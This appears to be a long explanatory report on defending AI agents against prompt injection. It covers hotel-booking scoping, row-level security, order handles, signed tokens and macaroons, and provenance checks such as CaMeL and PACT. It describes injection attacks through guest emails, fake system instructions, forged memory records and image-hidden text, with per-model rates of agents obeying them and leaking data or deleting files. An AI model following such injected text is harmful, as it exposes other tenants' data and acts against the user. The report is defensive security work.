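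A user can also approve limits in advance, such as "buy these shoes when the price drops below $100". The agent then signs the final mandates with its own key, and the merchant and payment companies check that the purchase is within the limits. Any pair of shoes that fits the signed description will pass, including a pair the user would have rejected. Limits on total spending also require a record of earlier payments. In the test by Kodathala and colleagues, two payments each within a budget both passed unless the software using AP2 recorded the earlier one.

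Shoppers cannot yet assume that AP2 will protect them. In UCP, a wider protocol for buying through agents, AP2 mandates are an optional extension and apply only if both the merchant and the agent's platform support them. The mandates authorize purchases, so the shop would need a similar signed record for its refunds, containing the order, the amount and the account that receives the money.

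## What is gained by taking user and tenant identifiers out of tool arguments?

The systems in the last section check values after the model has written them, but the model doesn't need to write values the host already knows. Quarkslab's shorter fix for its medical assistant removed the patient number from the tool's arguments and read it from John Doe's login. Developers can do the same with tenant identifiers, but they gain less when one user may access several tenants.

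### A manager with three hotels

Suppose a manager runs three hotels, the Harbour, the Park and the Station. Their bookings are in a database shared with other hotel companies. The manager asks an agent to answer this week's guest emails at the Harbour. The agent can call `get_reservations(hotel_id, limit)`, and the server checks every `hotel_id` against the list of hotels the manager may access.

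| Hotel in the call | On the manager's list? | Server's response |
|---|---|---|
| The Harbour | Yes | Returns the bookings |
| The Park | Yes | Returns the bookings |
| The Station | Yes | Returns the bookings |
| Another company's hotel | No | Refuses |

If a guest's email gets the model to write the Park's ID in a tool call, the server returns the Park's bookings. If each hotel has 5,000 bookings, the task concerns at most 5,000, but text injected through the email can get the model to retrieve any of the 15,000 bookings at the user's three hotels. For a regional director with 40 hotels, that total could be 200,000.

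Baig and colleagues propose a remedy with three main layers. The tools have no hotel argument, the server reads the permitted hotels from a signed token, and a filter below the tools restricts every query to those hotels.

### Removing the argument

The simplest case is the user's own ID. Firebase's *Securing AI agents and tool calls* describes a notes app that puts the logged-in user's ID in the prompt and relies on the model to copy it into a tool call. A user who types a different ID into the chat may receive someone else's notes. In the corrected version, the tool takes no arguments and reads the ID from the verified login.

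Microsoft's *LLM Prompt Injection Considerations With Tool Use* (2024) makes the same change to a tool that searches a user's transactions. The model still chooses the dates and search words, which depend on the user's question, but ordinary code supplies the user ID.

| Tool | Arguments the model writes before | Arguments the model writes after |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel bookings | `hotel_id`, `limit` | `limit` |
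| Notes | `uid` | None |
| Transaction search | `user_id`, `period_from`, `period_to`, `search_string` | `period_from`, `period_to`, `search_string` |

Agent frameworks support this pattern. LangChain's *How to pass run time values to tools* warns that letting the model control the user ID may be a security risk. Developers can label such an argument so that LangChain leaves it out of the schema it shows the model, and the application fills in the value before the tool runs. Genkit's *MCP Toolbox for Databases* describes a similar feature that takes the user and tenant IDs from a login token.

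A model can still write an argument that isn't in the schema, so the host should reject or overwrite it. After Baig and colleagues removed the hotel ID argument in their experiment, the MCP server refused any call that still contained one.

### Reading the scope from a signed token

Hiding an argument from the model doesn't make its value trustworthy. The application might, for example, fill it in from a web header that anyone can write. Baig and colleagues therefore take the value only from a signed token that lists the manager's hotels, which an identity provider (a login service) issues at login. The server checks the signature on each request, so it rejects a token if someone else has added a hotel to it. A gateway also deletes any identity header that the client sends.

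For services that many tenants share, *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) similarly recommends that every request carry a token naming the tenant and that each component check this token before serving data. This includes the cache, which might otherwise give one tenant an answer prepared for another.

Software that reads the token can still make mistakes. Baig and colleagues found during development that Python's usual test for digits also accepts numerals from other scripts, such as Arabic-Indic, so several group names that looked different to an administrator could give access to the same hotel. Their code now accepts only the digits 0 to 9. They also found that rejecting a whole token over one misplaced group membership had locked out a legitimate user. And if an administrator assigns the manager a hotel by mistake, the token will list that hotel and its signature will be valid.

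The token also does little good if the tool connects to the database with an account that can read everything. According to Microsoft, the harm from a wrong user ID depends on whose identity the tool uses. A tool that uses the application's identity may return any user's records, while one that uses the logged-in user's identity can reach only what that user may see, provided the service behind it checks the user's permissions. Firebase likewise recommends calling the service with the user's credential.

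### Filtering below the tool

If developers write the hotel filter into each tool, 30 tools and 20 tables give them up to 30 × 20 = 600 places to forget it. A tool with a missing filter returns other hotels' rows along with the right ones, without an error message.

With row-level security, the database applies the filter itself. If s is the set of hotels in the user's session and q is the condition in the tool's query, the database returns

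{r : hotel(r) ∈ s and q(r) is true}

The result can't include a row outside s, whatever condition the tool or the model writes for q. According to PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, the database normally tests its security rule on each row before it applies the query's own conditions. If a developer turns on row security for a table but writes no rule, ordinary users get no rows. Administrators bypass the rules, and so does the table's owner by default, so an agent's tools should connect through an account that is neither.

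Oracle demonstrates the approach with expense claims. Three people ask the same agent to show the claims they can access, and each time the agent calls the same tool, which runs the same query. Alice gets the one claim she submitted, Bob gets the two he must approve, and a finance user gets all three. Only the finance user sees the bank account numbers. The database applies these rules, so the model doesn't need to be given them.

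The filter also works when the model writes the whole query. Google Cloud's *Parameterized secure views overview* describes an airline customer who asks, "Where is my bag?" A model turns the question into a database query, which can read only a view containing that customer's bags. The application supplies the customer's ID separately. Google's *alloydb-ai-nl Tool* strongly recommends passing that ID through a parameter that the model can't see.

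MySQL, the database behind the hotel system that Baig and colleagues study, has no row-level security. They describe two substitutes.

| | Views in the database | One query builder in the application |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the database | A view for each table that holds tenants' data | None |
| If a tool's author forgets the filter | The database applies it anyway | The builder adds it, and a handwritten query causes an error |
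| If other code bypasses the filter | The database refuses to return the data | The code can read every hotel's data |

The views are safer, but the live system uses the query builder because changing the production database required separate approval. Baig and colleagues have tested the views' refusal only on a local copy.

Either filter has to cover every table a query reads. In the hotel system, a returning guest's booking at one hotel may point to a customer record that another hotel created. In the worst-affected link between two tables, 15.72% of rows pointed to another tenant's record. A query that filtered the bookings but not the customer records could reveal another hotel's guests, including their names and phone numbers. The query builder therefore adds the filter to both tables.

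### The 373-trial ablation

Baig and colleagues tested the first layer in an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a system while keeping the rest the same. Eight models acted as hotel assistants for a user who could access three hotels but was working at one. They used three versions of the tools:

- **Argument:** The model writes a hotel ID, and the server accepts any of the user's three hotels.
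- **No argument:** The tool has no hotel ID, and the session determines the hotel.
- **Argument and instruction:** The tool is the same as in the first version, but the prompt tells the model never to fetch another hotel's data.

Besides a few harmless control tasks, the test used three kinds of request. In one, the user said they were preparing a comparison and asked for another hotel's figures too. In another, the chat contained text styled as a privileged system instruction. In the third, an instruction was hidden in a guest's note that the tool returned. Baig and colleagues used the server's log to count leaks, meaning any case where the tools returned data from a hotel other than the one the user was working at.

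When the tools had a hotel argument, agents asked for the other hotel in 26 of the 41 comparison trials. The server returned the data all 26 times, which was certain in advance because it accepts any hotel on the user's list. The differences between models are more informative, and this table shows each model's leaks with the first version of the tools.

| Model | Comparison request | Fake system instruction | Hidden guest note |
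|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3 of 3 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Two small open models | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

The leaks in the first column may not be failures. The user asked for the comparison and was allowed to see both hotels, so many managers would want the agent to comply. Baig and colleagues chose an ordinary business request to show that you can't tell from its wording whether the data belongs in the current task. The other two columns contain clearer failures, with leaks in 46 of 132 trials (35%). In those columns, switching models could raise a company's leak rate from zero to more than half.

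Removing the argument is useful only if the agent can't change the session scope that replaces it. Once the argument was gone, the server accepted no call naming another hotel. The agent visibly tried to get the other hotel's data in 24 of the 56 comparison trials with this version. Twelve of the 56 still leaked, because the test stored the scope where agents could write to it. The deployed system keeps the scope in a signed token instead. It rejected all seven requests that Baig and colleagues sent with missing, altered or invalid credentials, though they did not test whether it accepts a valid token.

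### How well an instruction works

No data leaked in any of the 33 comparison trials with the written instruction, so the true leak rate is below about 10% at the 95% confidence level. But 15 of those trials used the GPT-5.6 models, which had also refused without the instruction. The evidence that the instruction works comes from Claude, which fetched the other hotel's data in all 18 trials without it and in none of the 18 with it.

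This large effect may not carry over to other models. Baig and colleagues did not try the instruction with GPT-5.4-mini or Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had followed the most injected text. They also report no leaks in 108 injection trials that used either the instruction or the tool without an argument. But all 108 used Claude or GPT-5.6, which had resisted the same injections without either protection, so these trials provide little evidence about whether the protections work.

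Instructions have been less effective in other cases. Quarkslab's similar instruction failed when a web page contradicted it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites work by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which models summarising meetings between several parties leaked private information about 40% of the time, despite explicit privacy instructions. A summary is a harder test than a tool call, because the model already has the private information and must decide sentence by sentence what to leave out.

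A server-side filter doesn't depend on the model in this way. In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) tested one on searches of 300 made-up documents belonging to finance, engineering and legal teams. A search engine ranks documents by how well they match the question, regardless of who owns them. Without a filter, 98% to 100% of searches for another team's material returned some of it. With the filter, none did, and neither did any of 90 searches containing injected instructions. As in the hotel test, the zeros follow from the design. Arceo and Narsing add that the filter must run on the server, because a compromised client could skip a filter it ran itself.

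### What the filter costs

A database can find one hotel's bookings quickly with an index, a sorted list of where each hotel's rows are. Finding bookings for a set of hotels is harder if the query receives the set as a single piece of text, as it does in the views that Baig and colleagues designed. The obvious ways to check whether a row's hotel is in the set make the database read the whole index.

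With three hotels, the slowest of these tests took 5.8 seconds on a large table. Baig and colleagues rewrote the query so that the database turns the set into a small temporary table and looks up each hotel in turn. The rewritten query took 0.10 seconds, which is 57 times faster. The rewrite helps only where the hotel column has an index, and about one-fifth of the tables they checked had none.

The live query builder avoids this problem by writing the hotel numbers directly into each query, but it can be slow. A query for three hotels took 0.45 seconds, compared with 0.07 for the hotel filter alone. About 90% of the difference came from a condition that excludes deleted records, which had no suitable index. Between 10 and 15 hotels, the database switched to a much slower method, and the time rose from 1.1 seconds to 10. The query form designed for the views took 1.5 seconds with 20 hotels,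 so the safer design is also faster for managers with many hotels. A better index might fix the query builder, but Baig and colleagues couldn't add one because their copy of the database was read-only.

They also open a new database connection for every request so that one user's scope can't carry over to the next user. Each connection took 0.64 seconds, partly because of their private network link. Reusing connections and resetting the scope each time would be faster, but a failed reset would show one user another user's data without raising an error.

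The filter can also make answers incomplete. In one busy table, more than three-quarters of the rows had no hotel recorded, so the filter hid them from everyone. Hiding them is safe, but a manager who asked the agent for a total could get a figure that was far too low.

Arceo and Narsing found a similar effect in document search. Their filter added only about 19 milliseconds, but some databases apply it after the search has picked the best matches. If most of those matches belong to other tenants, few results remain. The share of relevant passages in the top five results fell from 100% in a collection of 100 passages to 0.2% in one of 50,000. Databases that apply the filter during the search avoid this problem.

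### Three hotels in the token, one in the task

In the ablation, the session named the one hotel where the user was working. In the deployed system, the token lists every hotel the user may access, and Baig and colleagues argue only that the tools never return data from outside that list. This protects other companies' bookings, even if a tool's author forgot a check, and it limits the agent to the right hotel when the user has only one. But for the manager of three hotels, whose task concerns only the Harbour, the design enforces the entitlement to all three rather than the task scope. An agent following injected text can therefore still reach 15,000 bookings, as it could when the tools had a hotel argument.

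For tools that have to work on one hotel at a time, the design has an earlier tool list the user's hotels and checks the selection against the token. If the model makes that selection, a guest's email can influence it just as it could influence `hotel_id`. The system's log wouldn't reveal the error, because it records which tables a query read but not which hotel the query was for.

To protect the other two hotels, the host needs a smaller scope S that the model doesn't choose. It could take S from something the manager does outside the chat, such as opening the Harbour's page, and request a token for that hotel alone. For a user p with entitlement E(p), the data within reach then becomes

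Reachable(p, S) = ⋃ Rows(t), over every t in S, where S ⊆ E(p)

With only the Harbour in S, that is 5,000 bookings. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends this kind of permission for high-stakes work, lasting only as long as the immediate task. The drawback is that a manager who wants to compare the Harbour with the Park would have to start a session that covers both, and a manager who has to do this often may leave all three selected.

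In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) try to derive the task scope from the user's request. They point out that a spending limit of $500 doesn't entitle an agent to pay $499 when the user said $100. In their system, PAuth, each service receives the user's request directly and uses its own language model to work out which calls the task implies.

1. A user asks the agent to pay Citi a quarter of their Citi balance from their Chase account.
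2. Chase reads the request and expects one transfer to Citi, equal to the Citi balance divided by four.
3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $400 in a signed message, so the agent can't change it.
4. Chase accepts a transfer of $100 to Citi. If the agent requests $101 or names another recipient, Chase asks the user first.

PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks in the researchers' own benchmark and blocked all 634 altered calls. The user didn't have to approve each step, which matters because 44 of the tasks needed at least three tool calls. But every service must run a language model that interprets the request correctly, and Sharma and colleagues assume that the request is unambiguous. The booking service could identify the expected hotel from "Show this week's bookings at the Harbour", but if the request were only "Show this week's bookings", it would still need to know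 which hotel's page the manager had open.

The refunds clerk's login has the same limit. It identifies the clerk and the shop, so the host can fill in `shop_id` without the model, but the clerk or the agent still has to choose the order that contained the broken kettle.

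## When the model must choose a record, can it do so without writing the real identifier?

The host can identify the shop a refund belongs to from the clerk's login, but the agent may still have to pick the order. It can do this without writing the real order number if the host withholds those numbers and gives the model short labels such as `order-1`, which work only for this clerk and this session. The design borrows from Hardy's capabilities, which are references that both name a thing and grant the right to use it.

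### A name that carries its own permission

In Hardy's preferred design, the Tymshare compiler receives capabilities instead of bare file names. The operators give it a capability for the statistics file, and the user gives it another for the debugging output's destination. A user without a capability for the billing file cannot make the compiler write there by typing the file's name. Hardy's team had feared that capabilities would fill up the computer's storage, but their systems usually turned out smaller than ones based on access lists.

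Miller and colleagues call this link between naming and permission "no designation without authority". They contrast it with permissions that work like keys, where a stranger can point at a door without having its key, and a program that tries every key on its ring can open that door for them.

A Unix file descriptor is close to a capability. When a program opens a file, the operating system adds the file to a table and gives the program a small number, the descriptor. The number identifies the file only within that program's table, and a program can't gain access to a file by guessing one. In a University of Texas lecture's fix for Hardy's compiler, a launcher with limited permissions opens the debugging file and passes the descriptor to the compiler. If the launcher has no access to the billing file, it can't get a descriptor for that file to pass on.

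A language model can't hold a capability in this strict sense, because it produces only text and anyone can write any text, so the software around the model has to hold it. In *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), a coding agent's harness keeps a set of capabilities written Cap[e, φ], where e is a type of effect, such as reading a file, and φ is a test on the arguments, such as whether the path lies in a permitted folder. A call may run if the harness holds a capability with the right effect and the arguments pass its test. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) enforces limits in the operating system. Each agent runs in its own compartment on seL4, a small kernel, and can reach only the objects that the system's builder gave it. The build tool also writes a readable list of everything each compartment holds.

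Some "capabilities" in this field work differently from Hardy's. One defence tags each value with its origin and who may read it. In the mailing-list thread *Capabilities and prompt injection*, the person who coined the term "ocap" for object capabilities says this sounds like taint tracking, which may be useful but is a different technique.

### A handle table

Suppose the clerk tells the agent to refund the customer whose kettle arrived broken. The agent searches this week's kettle orders, and the host finds two, 4417 and 4471. The host sends the model the handles `order-1` and `order-2`, each with a short description, and stores the real order numbers in a table. The table also contains a row for a colleague who is working on something else.

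| Handle | Real order | User and session | Permitted action | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `order-1` | 4417 | The clerk, session A | One refund of up to £40 to the account that paid | 11:30 |
| `order-2` | 4471 | The clerk, session A | One refund of up to £40 to the account that paid | 11:30 |
| `order-3` | 4502 | A colleague, session B | One refund of up to £25 to the account that paid | 11:45 |

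The refund tool now takes a handle h instead of an order number. For a requested action a, the host applies this rule:

Resolve(h) = the real order in row h, if user(h) = u, session(h) = s, action(h) allows a, and now < expiry(h); otherwise refuse

The user u and the session s come from the login, so the model can't change them.

| The model writes | What the host finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `order-1` | A current row for this clerk and session | The shop refunds order 4417, as the clerk wanted |
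| `order-8`, which the model invented | No row | The host refuses |
| `order-3`, which belongs to the colleague | A row for another user and session | The host refuses |
| `order-2` | A current row for this clerk and session | The shop refunds order 4471, which is the wrong customer's |

A lookup is enough to accept `order-1` and to refuse the invented handle and the colleague's handle. It can't catch the mistake in the last row, because the clerk is allowed to refund both orders and nothing in the table records which kettle was broken.

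The host should never reuse a handle. If every session started again at `order-1`, a colleague's `order-2` pasted into this clerk's chat would refer to the clerk's own `order-2`. The descriptions should come from the shop's records, or a customer could write a note that makes 4471 look like the broken kettle. Short handles are easy to copy, but `order-1` and `order-2` differ by only one digit. If the model gets that digit wrong at random, it writes the other valid handle one time in nine. Handles that use different words, such as `order-fern` and `order-tide`, would avoid this.

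The session check also helps when agents talk to each other. *AGENTCAP* (2026) ties each capability to one agent and one session, and a gateway checks it just before the call reaches an MCP server. A subagent that reads `order-1` in another agent's message therefore can't use it unless its parent has delegated that authority.

There seems to be no published count of invented handles, but *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (Iyer, 2026) studied similar errors, in which models call nonexistent tools or use undeclared arguments. Ten models made 322 such errors. They called invented tools 34 times through an interface that accepted free-form JSON and 3 times through the other interface. Larger models did no better. Iyer's remedy is to look up every call in a register of real tools. With handles, the host can also list the two valid ones in the tool's schema, which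 should prevent most inventions, and then check the handle when the call arrives.

### Who fills the table

The table holds only two of the 400,000 orders in the shop's database, but the model wrote the search that selected them. If a forged email gets the model to search for order 4502, the host will issue this clerk a handle for that order too. If searches are unrestricted, the model can fill the table, a few orders at a time, with every order the clerk may refund. To keep the table small, the host has to restrict the search by something the model doesn't write, such as the email address of the customer whose message the clerk has open.

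The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points to the same weakness in delegation. Cryptography can stop an agent from passing on more permission than it received, but a model may have chosen the scope of the original permission.

*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) tries to control that first choice. A model drafts a "capability lease" that names an operation, an object, the arguments, a budget, an expiry time and how far the agent may delegate. Ordinary code then accepts or rejects the lease. Each field must come from exactly one kind of source, and a lease can narrow the user's authority but never widen it. The prototype gives no authority to text of unclear origin, such as a pasted document, so if the clerk pastes a customer's email into the chat, an order number in that email can't become the object of a lease.

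### Tokens that carry their own limits

A handle works only where the host's table is available. If the payment service belongs to another company, the host can instead send a signed token that contains the limits. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) proposes a token that lists the agent's identity, who granted the permission, the target and the restrictions. In the kettle example, the token might allow one refund of up to £40 on order 4417 before 11:30.

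The issuer can protect such a token with a message authentication code (MAC):

tag = MAC(k, message)

The service that checks the token also has the secret key k, so it can recalculate the tag and compare. As Leong (2026) notes in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, a match doesn't prove which side made the tag, because both have the key. A match therefore can't settle a dispute between the shop and the payment service. It doesn't prove that the message is new either, so a token also needs an expiry time and a single-use number.

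| | Short handle | Signed token |
|---|---|---|
| Where the limits are | In the host's table | In the token |
| Who can check it | The host | Any service with the right key |
| How to withdraw it early | Delete the row | Keep a list of withdrawn tokens |
| What a thief can do with a copy | Nothing from another session | Use it, unless the service also checks who is presenting it |

Deleting a row works because the model never had direct access to the order. Miller and colleagues describe the same method for ordinary programs. Alice gives Bob a reference to a forwarder, which passes his requests to the resource, and she can switch the forwarder off later.

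Macaroons are tokens that their holders can restrict further. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a macaroon as a bearer credential, meaning that whoever has it can use it, with added conditions called caveats that can only reduce what it allows. The tags form a chain in which each one is the key for the next:

t₀ = MAC(k, "refunds at this shop")

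t₁ = MAC(t₀, "order 4417 only")

t₂ = MAC(t₁, "at most £15")

A coordinator that holds t₁ can add the £15 limit and give a subagent t₂ without contacting the issuer. To remove the limit, the subagent would need t₁, which nobody can compute from t₂. The payment service holds k, so it can recalculate the whole chain and check each caveat. Other caveats might limit the time, the account or the session. A caveat such as "only the order the clerk meant" would be useless because the payment service could not check it.

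The model shouldn't handle either kind of token, because it might miscopy a long string, or injected text might cause it to send the token to a stranger. A host can combine the two methods by letting the model write `order-1` and replacing that label with a token before the request reaches the payment service.

### An experiment with tokens issued in advance

Leong tested this kind of protection on an agent that could delete files. An attacker placed forged instructions in material the agent read. One program checked memory records before the model saw them and discarded any without a valid signature. Another refused any deletion without a valid token that the system had issued in advance.

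With both protections on, no unauthorised deletion ran in any of the 12 combinations of four models and three attack channels, each tested in 150 trials. The true rate for any one combination could be as high as 2.5%. Of 600 legitimate deletions, 599 ran, and the rate for each model was between 99.3% and 100%. That figure counts calls that had a token and went through, so it doesn't measure how often an agent finished the whole cleanup.

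The models' behavior accounts for little of these zeros. In a separate test of the token check, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.1 attempted the forbidden deletion in at least 99.4% of trials, and the check blocked every attempt. Claude Haiku 4.5 never attempted it. The check would block a forbidden deletion whatever the model wrote, as long as every deletion had to pass through it.

Leong also tried records in which a legitimate program had signed the attacker's text. The signatures were valid, so the records reached the models, which attempted the requested action in 62% to 100% of trials. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-nano, the token check blocked every attempt, because the misled program could sign records but not issue tokens. For GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano, the requested action needed no token, and it reached the tool in 38% and 100% of trials, respectively.

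Leong did not test a misled program that can issue tokens, which would be more dangerous because it could turn the attacker's request into a valid permission. The shop's host is in this position whenever it issues handles for whatever the model searches for.

Another experiment used real files to measure what happens when the attacker asks for something the token allows. The system held a token for deleting files in one folder, and GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro read signed text containing the attacker's request. All 83 attempts to delete something outside the folder failed. In 34 of them, the path named a link inside the folder that led out of it. Checking only the path would have allowed all 34, so the system has to follow the link before it decides. But when the attacker named a target inside the folder, the token was valid for the request, and the agent deleted files there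 in 31 of 42 trials (74%).

Legitimate deletions went through in 120 of 150 trials, mostly because a limit on output length cut off Claude's calls in the others. With a higher limit, 144 went through.

### A ledger behind the handles

A host can also record what each handle depends on. In *Agentic AI Defense*, Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026) built such a system for MCP. They were concerned with instructions that are hidden in images, such as the logo in an email signature, and become readable only when a tool decodes the image.

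1. A tool returns a result. The layer between the agents and the tools stores it in a ledger, with a trust label and a list of the earlier results it depends on.
2. If the tool decodes hidden or encoded content, the layer marks the result as untrusted. Anything that depends on an untrusted result is untrusted too.
3. The layer signs the record with σ = HMAC(k, p‖t‖τ‖π‖δ) and gives the agent a handle for it. HMAC is a common type of MAC, and ‖ joins the parts together. They are the result p, the tool t, the trust label τ, the origin π and the dependencies δ. No agent ever receives k.
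4. When an agent requests a critical action, the layer traces the handles back through the ledger. It blocks the call if it finds an untrusted result or if the agent has received untrusted content by any other route it monitors.

The last check deals with a misled agent that presents a valid handle for something irrelevant. In the test, an agent decoded an instruction to export secrets, then requested the export but attached only the handle of a harmless configuration file. The handle's signature was genuine, but the ledger showed that the agent had also received the decoded text.

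Yocam and colleagues switched off parts of the system to see which attacks each one stops.

| Version | Hidden instruction | Valid handle for an irrelevant file | Forged label sent to another server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Without signatures | Blocked | Blocked | Succeeded |
| Without the ledger | Blocked | Succeeded | Blocked |

The other server can't read the ledger, so it has to rely on the signature. The full system stopped all 24 hidden instructions in the main test, while a keyword filter missed 15. These counts don't measure how often a current model would obey such instructions, because fixed code makes the decision and the agents ran on a model with only half a billion parameters.

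Tracing a handle took 0.07 milliseconds with ten dependencies and 6.6 milliseconds with a thousand. Wrongful refusals are a bigger drawback than this delay. The system blocked one of three legitimate tasks, a payment whose invoice number a tool had read from an image. All three went through once someone could approve that particular number, with a record of the approval.

The shop would have a harder choice about whether to register its email tool. Under the published rule, a result counts as untrusted only if it comes from or depends on a registered decoding tool. An ordinary email tool isn't registered, so a plain sentence asking for a refund on order 4471 would pass. If the shop registered the tool, the layer would block every refund that began with a customer's message until someone approved it. The host still couldn't determine which order contained the broken kettle under either setting.

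### A deputy that can't tell instructions from data

Miller and colleagues defend capabilities on the condition that the deputy keeps each authority tied to the purpose it was given for. Hardy's compiler could do this, because its programmers would write separate lines of code for the statistics and the debugging output. A model, however, chooses between `order-1` and `order-2` by reading text, some of which may come from an attacker, and, as David C described, it doesn't keep instructions separate from data. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, concludes from this that the traditional repairs for a confused deputy don't apply to language models.

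Even ordinary programs can fail in this way. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, give a formal definition under which a program is safe if at least one of these statements is true of every location r that an attacker wants to change:

- The final value of r is the same whatever the attacker does.
- The attacker could have written that final value to r directly.

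Capabilities stop attacks in which the attacker supplies the reference, as the user did with the billing file, because the attacker can't obtain a reference to a forbidden location. They don't stop attacks on a program that already holds the reference. Rajani and colleagues give this example:

if x then r := 41, else r := 42

The attacker can set x but can't write to r. The program writes to r with its own capability, and the attacker decides which number it writes. The refunds agent has the same structure, with the customer's email in place of x and two orders in place of the two numbers.

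In their model, Rajani and colleagues prove that capabilities stop every confused deputy attack if the deputy starts with no reference to anything the attacker wants but can't write to. They call this restriction extremely strong. A refunds agent can't meet it, because the agent needs authority over orders that the attacker isn't allowed to refund.

So the objection is right about the choice between valid handles. It doesn't follow that handles are useless, because they still limit what a completely misled model can do. If R(h) is the most that handle h allows the agent to pay, then

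loss ≤ Σ R(h), over every handle h in the session's table

With two single-use handles worth £40 each, the shop can lose at most £80, and the money can go only to the customers who bought those kettles. If the model could write any order number and the shop's 400,000 orders averaged £40, the limit would be £16 million. The £80 limit holds even if the model fails to recognise an injected instruction, provided the host stops the model from adding handles through new searches.

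*DelegateGuard* (2026) gives each capability a purpose to narrow the choice further. A call passes only if its holder, purpose, operation, data and destination all fit the grant, and every grant behind the call is still active. For the kettle, the purpose might be "refund damaged goods". If the model states the purpose, it can give the same one for either order, so the purpose check helps only if other software checks the shop's records for a damage report on the order.

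If the clerk starts from the page for order 4417, the host can issue a single handle, so the model cannot pick the wrong one. If the clerk starts from a vague request and the search finds two kettle orders, the host can show both, with the customers' names from the shop's records, and issue a handle for the one the clerk clicks. This adds a click to each ambiguous refund, and the clerk may still choose the wrong order.

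## Can the origin of a value decide whether it may name a target?

A handle limits which orders an agent can refund, but it doesn't show why the model wrote `order-2` instead of `order-1`. The host can also track provenance, a record of the sources that produced or influenced each value. It could then accept an order number that the clerk typed and refuse one that appeared only in a stranger's email.

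*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to boss@company.com. The content of the email has to come from the page, because the user asked for a summary of it, but only the user should choose the recipient.

| | Source of the recipient | Source of the body | Should the call run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal request | The user | The web page | Yes |
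| Attack | The web page | The web page | No |

An ordinary activity log can't distinguish these two cases. As the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out, a log may show that an agent opened a page and later sent an email, but not which parts of the email came from the page.

A single label for the whole call doesn't help either, because both calls contain text from the web. If the host blocks every call that contains web text, it blocks the normal email, but if it allows such calls, it also lets the attacker's address through. The host has to check the recipient and the body separately.

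### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

In an ordinary agent, one model reads a web page and then writes every argument, so the page may have influenced all of them. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that a rule requiring trusted arguments would therefore always fail for such an agent. CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, avoids this by dividing the work between two models.

The division builds on a design that the software developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains CaMeL with the example of a user who wants the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a meeting reminder.

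1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder.
2. CaMeL's interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and tags it as untrusted.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address.
4. The interpreter stores the address in a variable. The address inherits the email's tags, which record its source and who may read it.
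5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter runs a policy on the call. If the address is one the user already trusts, the email goes out. Otherwise, CaMeL can ask the user.

Text hidden in the email can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads it, but it can still make the second model return the wrong address. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL adds the tags and policies to address this remaining weakness. Each policy is a small piece of code that receives the tool's name, the arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

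Since the plan is a program, other software can also inspect it before any tool runs. Nikolaou and colleagues convert the plan into a map of every path it could take and check those paths against rules such as "never send money if the recipient or the amount came from an untrusted source". If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives a description of that path and can write a new plan. The software still can't check the actual address until the agent has found it.

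CaMeL has drawbacks beyond the unfinished AgentDojo tasks described earlier. In tests of AuthGraph and its rivals, Wang and colleagues found that CaMeL took about nine times as long as an undefended agent. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, agents using CaMeL completed no tasks. Planning in advance works much better for "send Bob a reminder" than for "deal with the urgent messages in my inbox", because the planning model can't read the inbox first.

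### PACT's argument roles

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* proposes PACT, a system that keeps the ordinary agent and adds a check between the model and its tools. Each tool argument has one of six roles, and the role determines which sources may supply the argument.

| Role | Examples | Lowest source it normally accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Recipient, account, web address, file path | The user |
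| Command | Shell command, query that changes data | The user or a trusted constant, depending on the tool |
| Credential | Password, API key | A trusted constant |
| Content | Message body, summary | Outside content |
| Selector | Record ID, search filter | Depends on the tool |
| Control | A setting that allows overwriting | Depends on the tool, with a cautious default |

PACT ranks sources by trust:

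trusted constant > user > tool output > outside content

When the agent combines two values, a and b, the result v keeps the sources of both and takes the lower trust level:

origins(v) = origins(a) ∪ origins(b)

trust(v) = min(trust(a), trust(b))

Just before a tool runs, PACT tests each argument v against its role r:

trust(v) ≥ minimum(r) and origins(v) ∩ forbidden(r) = ∅

It also blocks the call if a value has an unmet condition attached. In the email example, the summary passes because the body may contain outside content, but an address from the web page fails because a target must come from the user or a trusted constant. If another tool reformats that address first, its list of origins still includes the web page, so the agent can't hide the source by passing a value through several steps.

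These rules would block the shop's refund, because the customer's account number comes from the payment records, not the clerk, and PACT ranks tool output below the user. To allow for such cases, PACT lets a trusted procedure certify a value for a particular role. For example, code that looks up the payment for order 4417 could certify the account for `payout_account`. The certificate leaves the value's list of origins intact, and the agent can't use it to fill a different role.

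### How well PACT works

The first test had nine harmless calls and eight attacks, and the researchers supplied the correct role and source for every argument.

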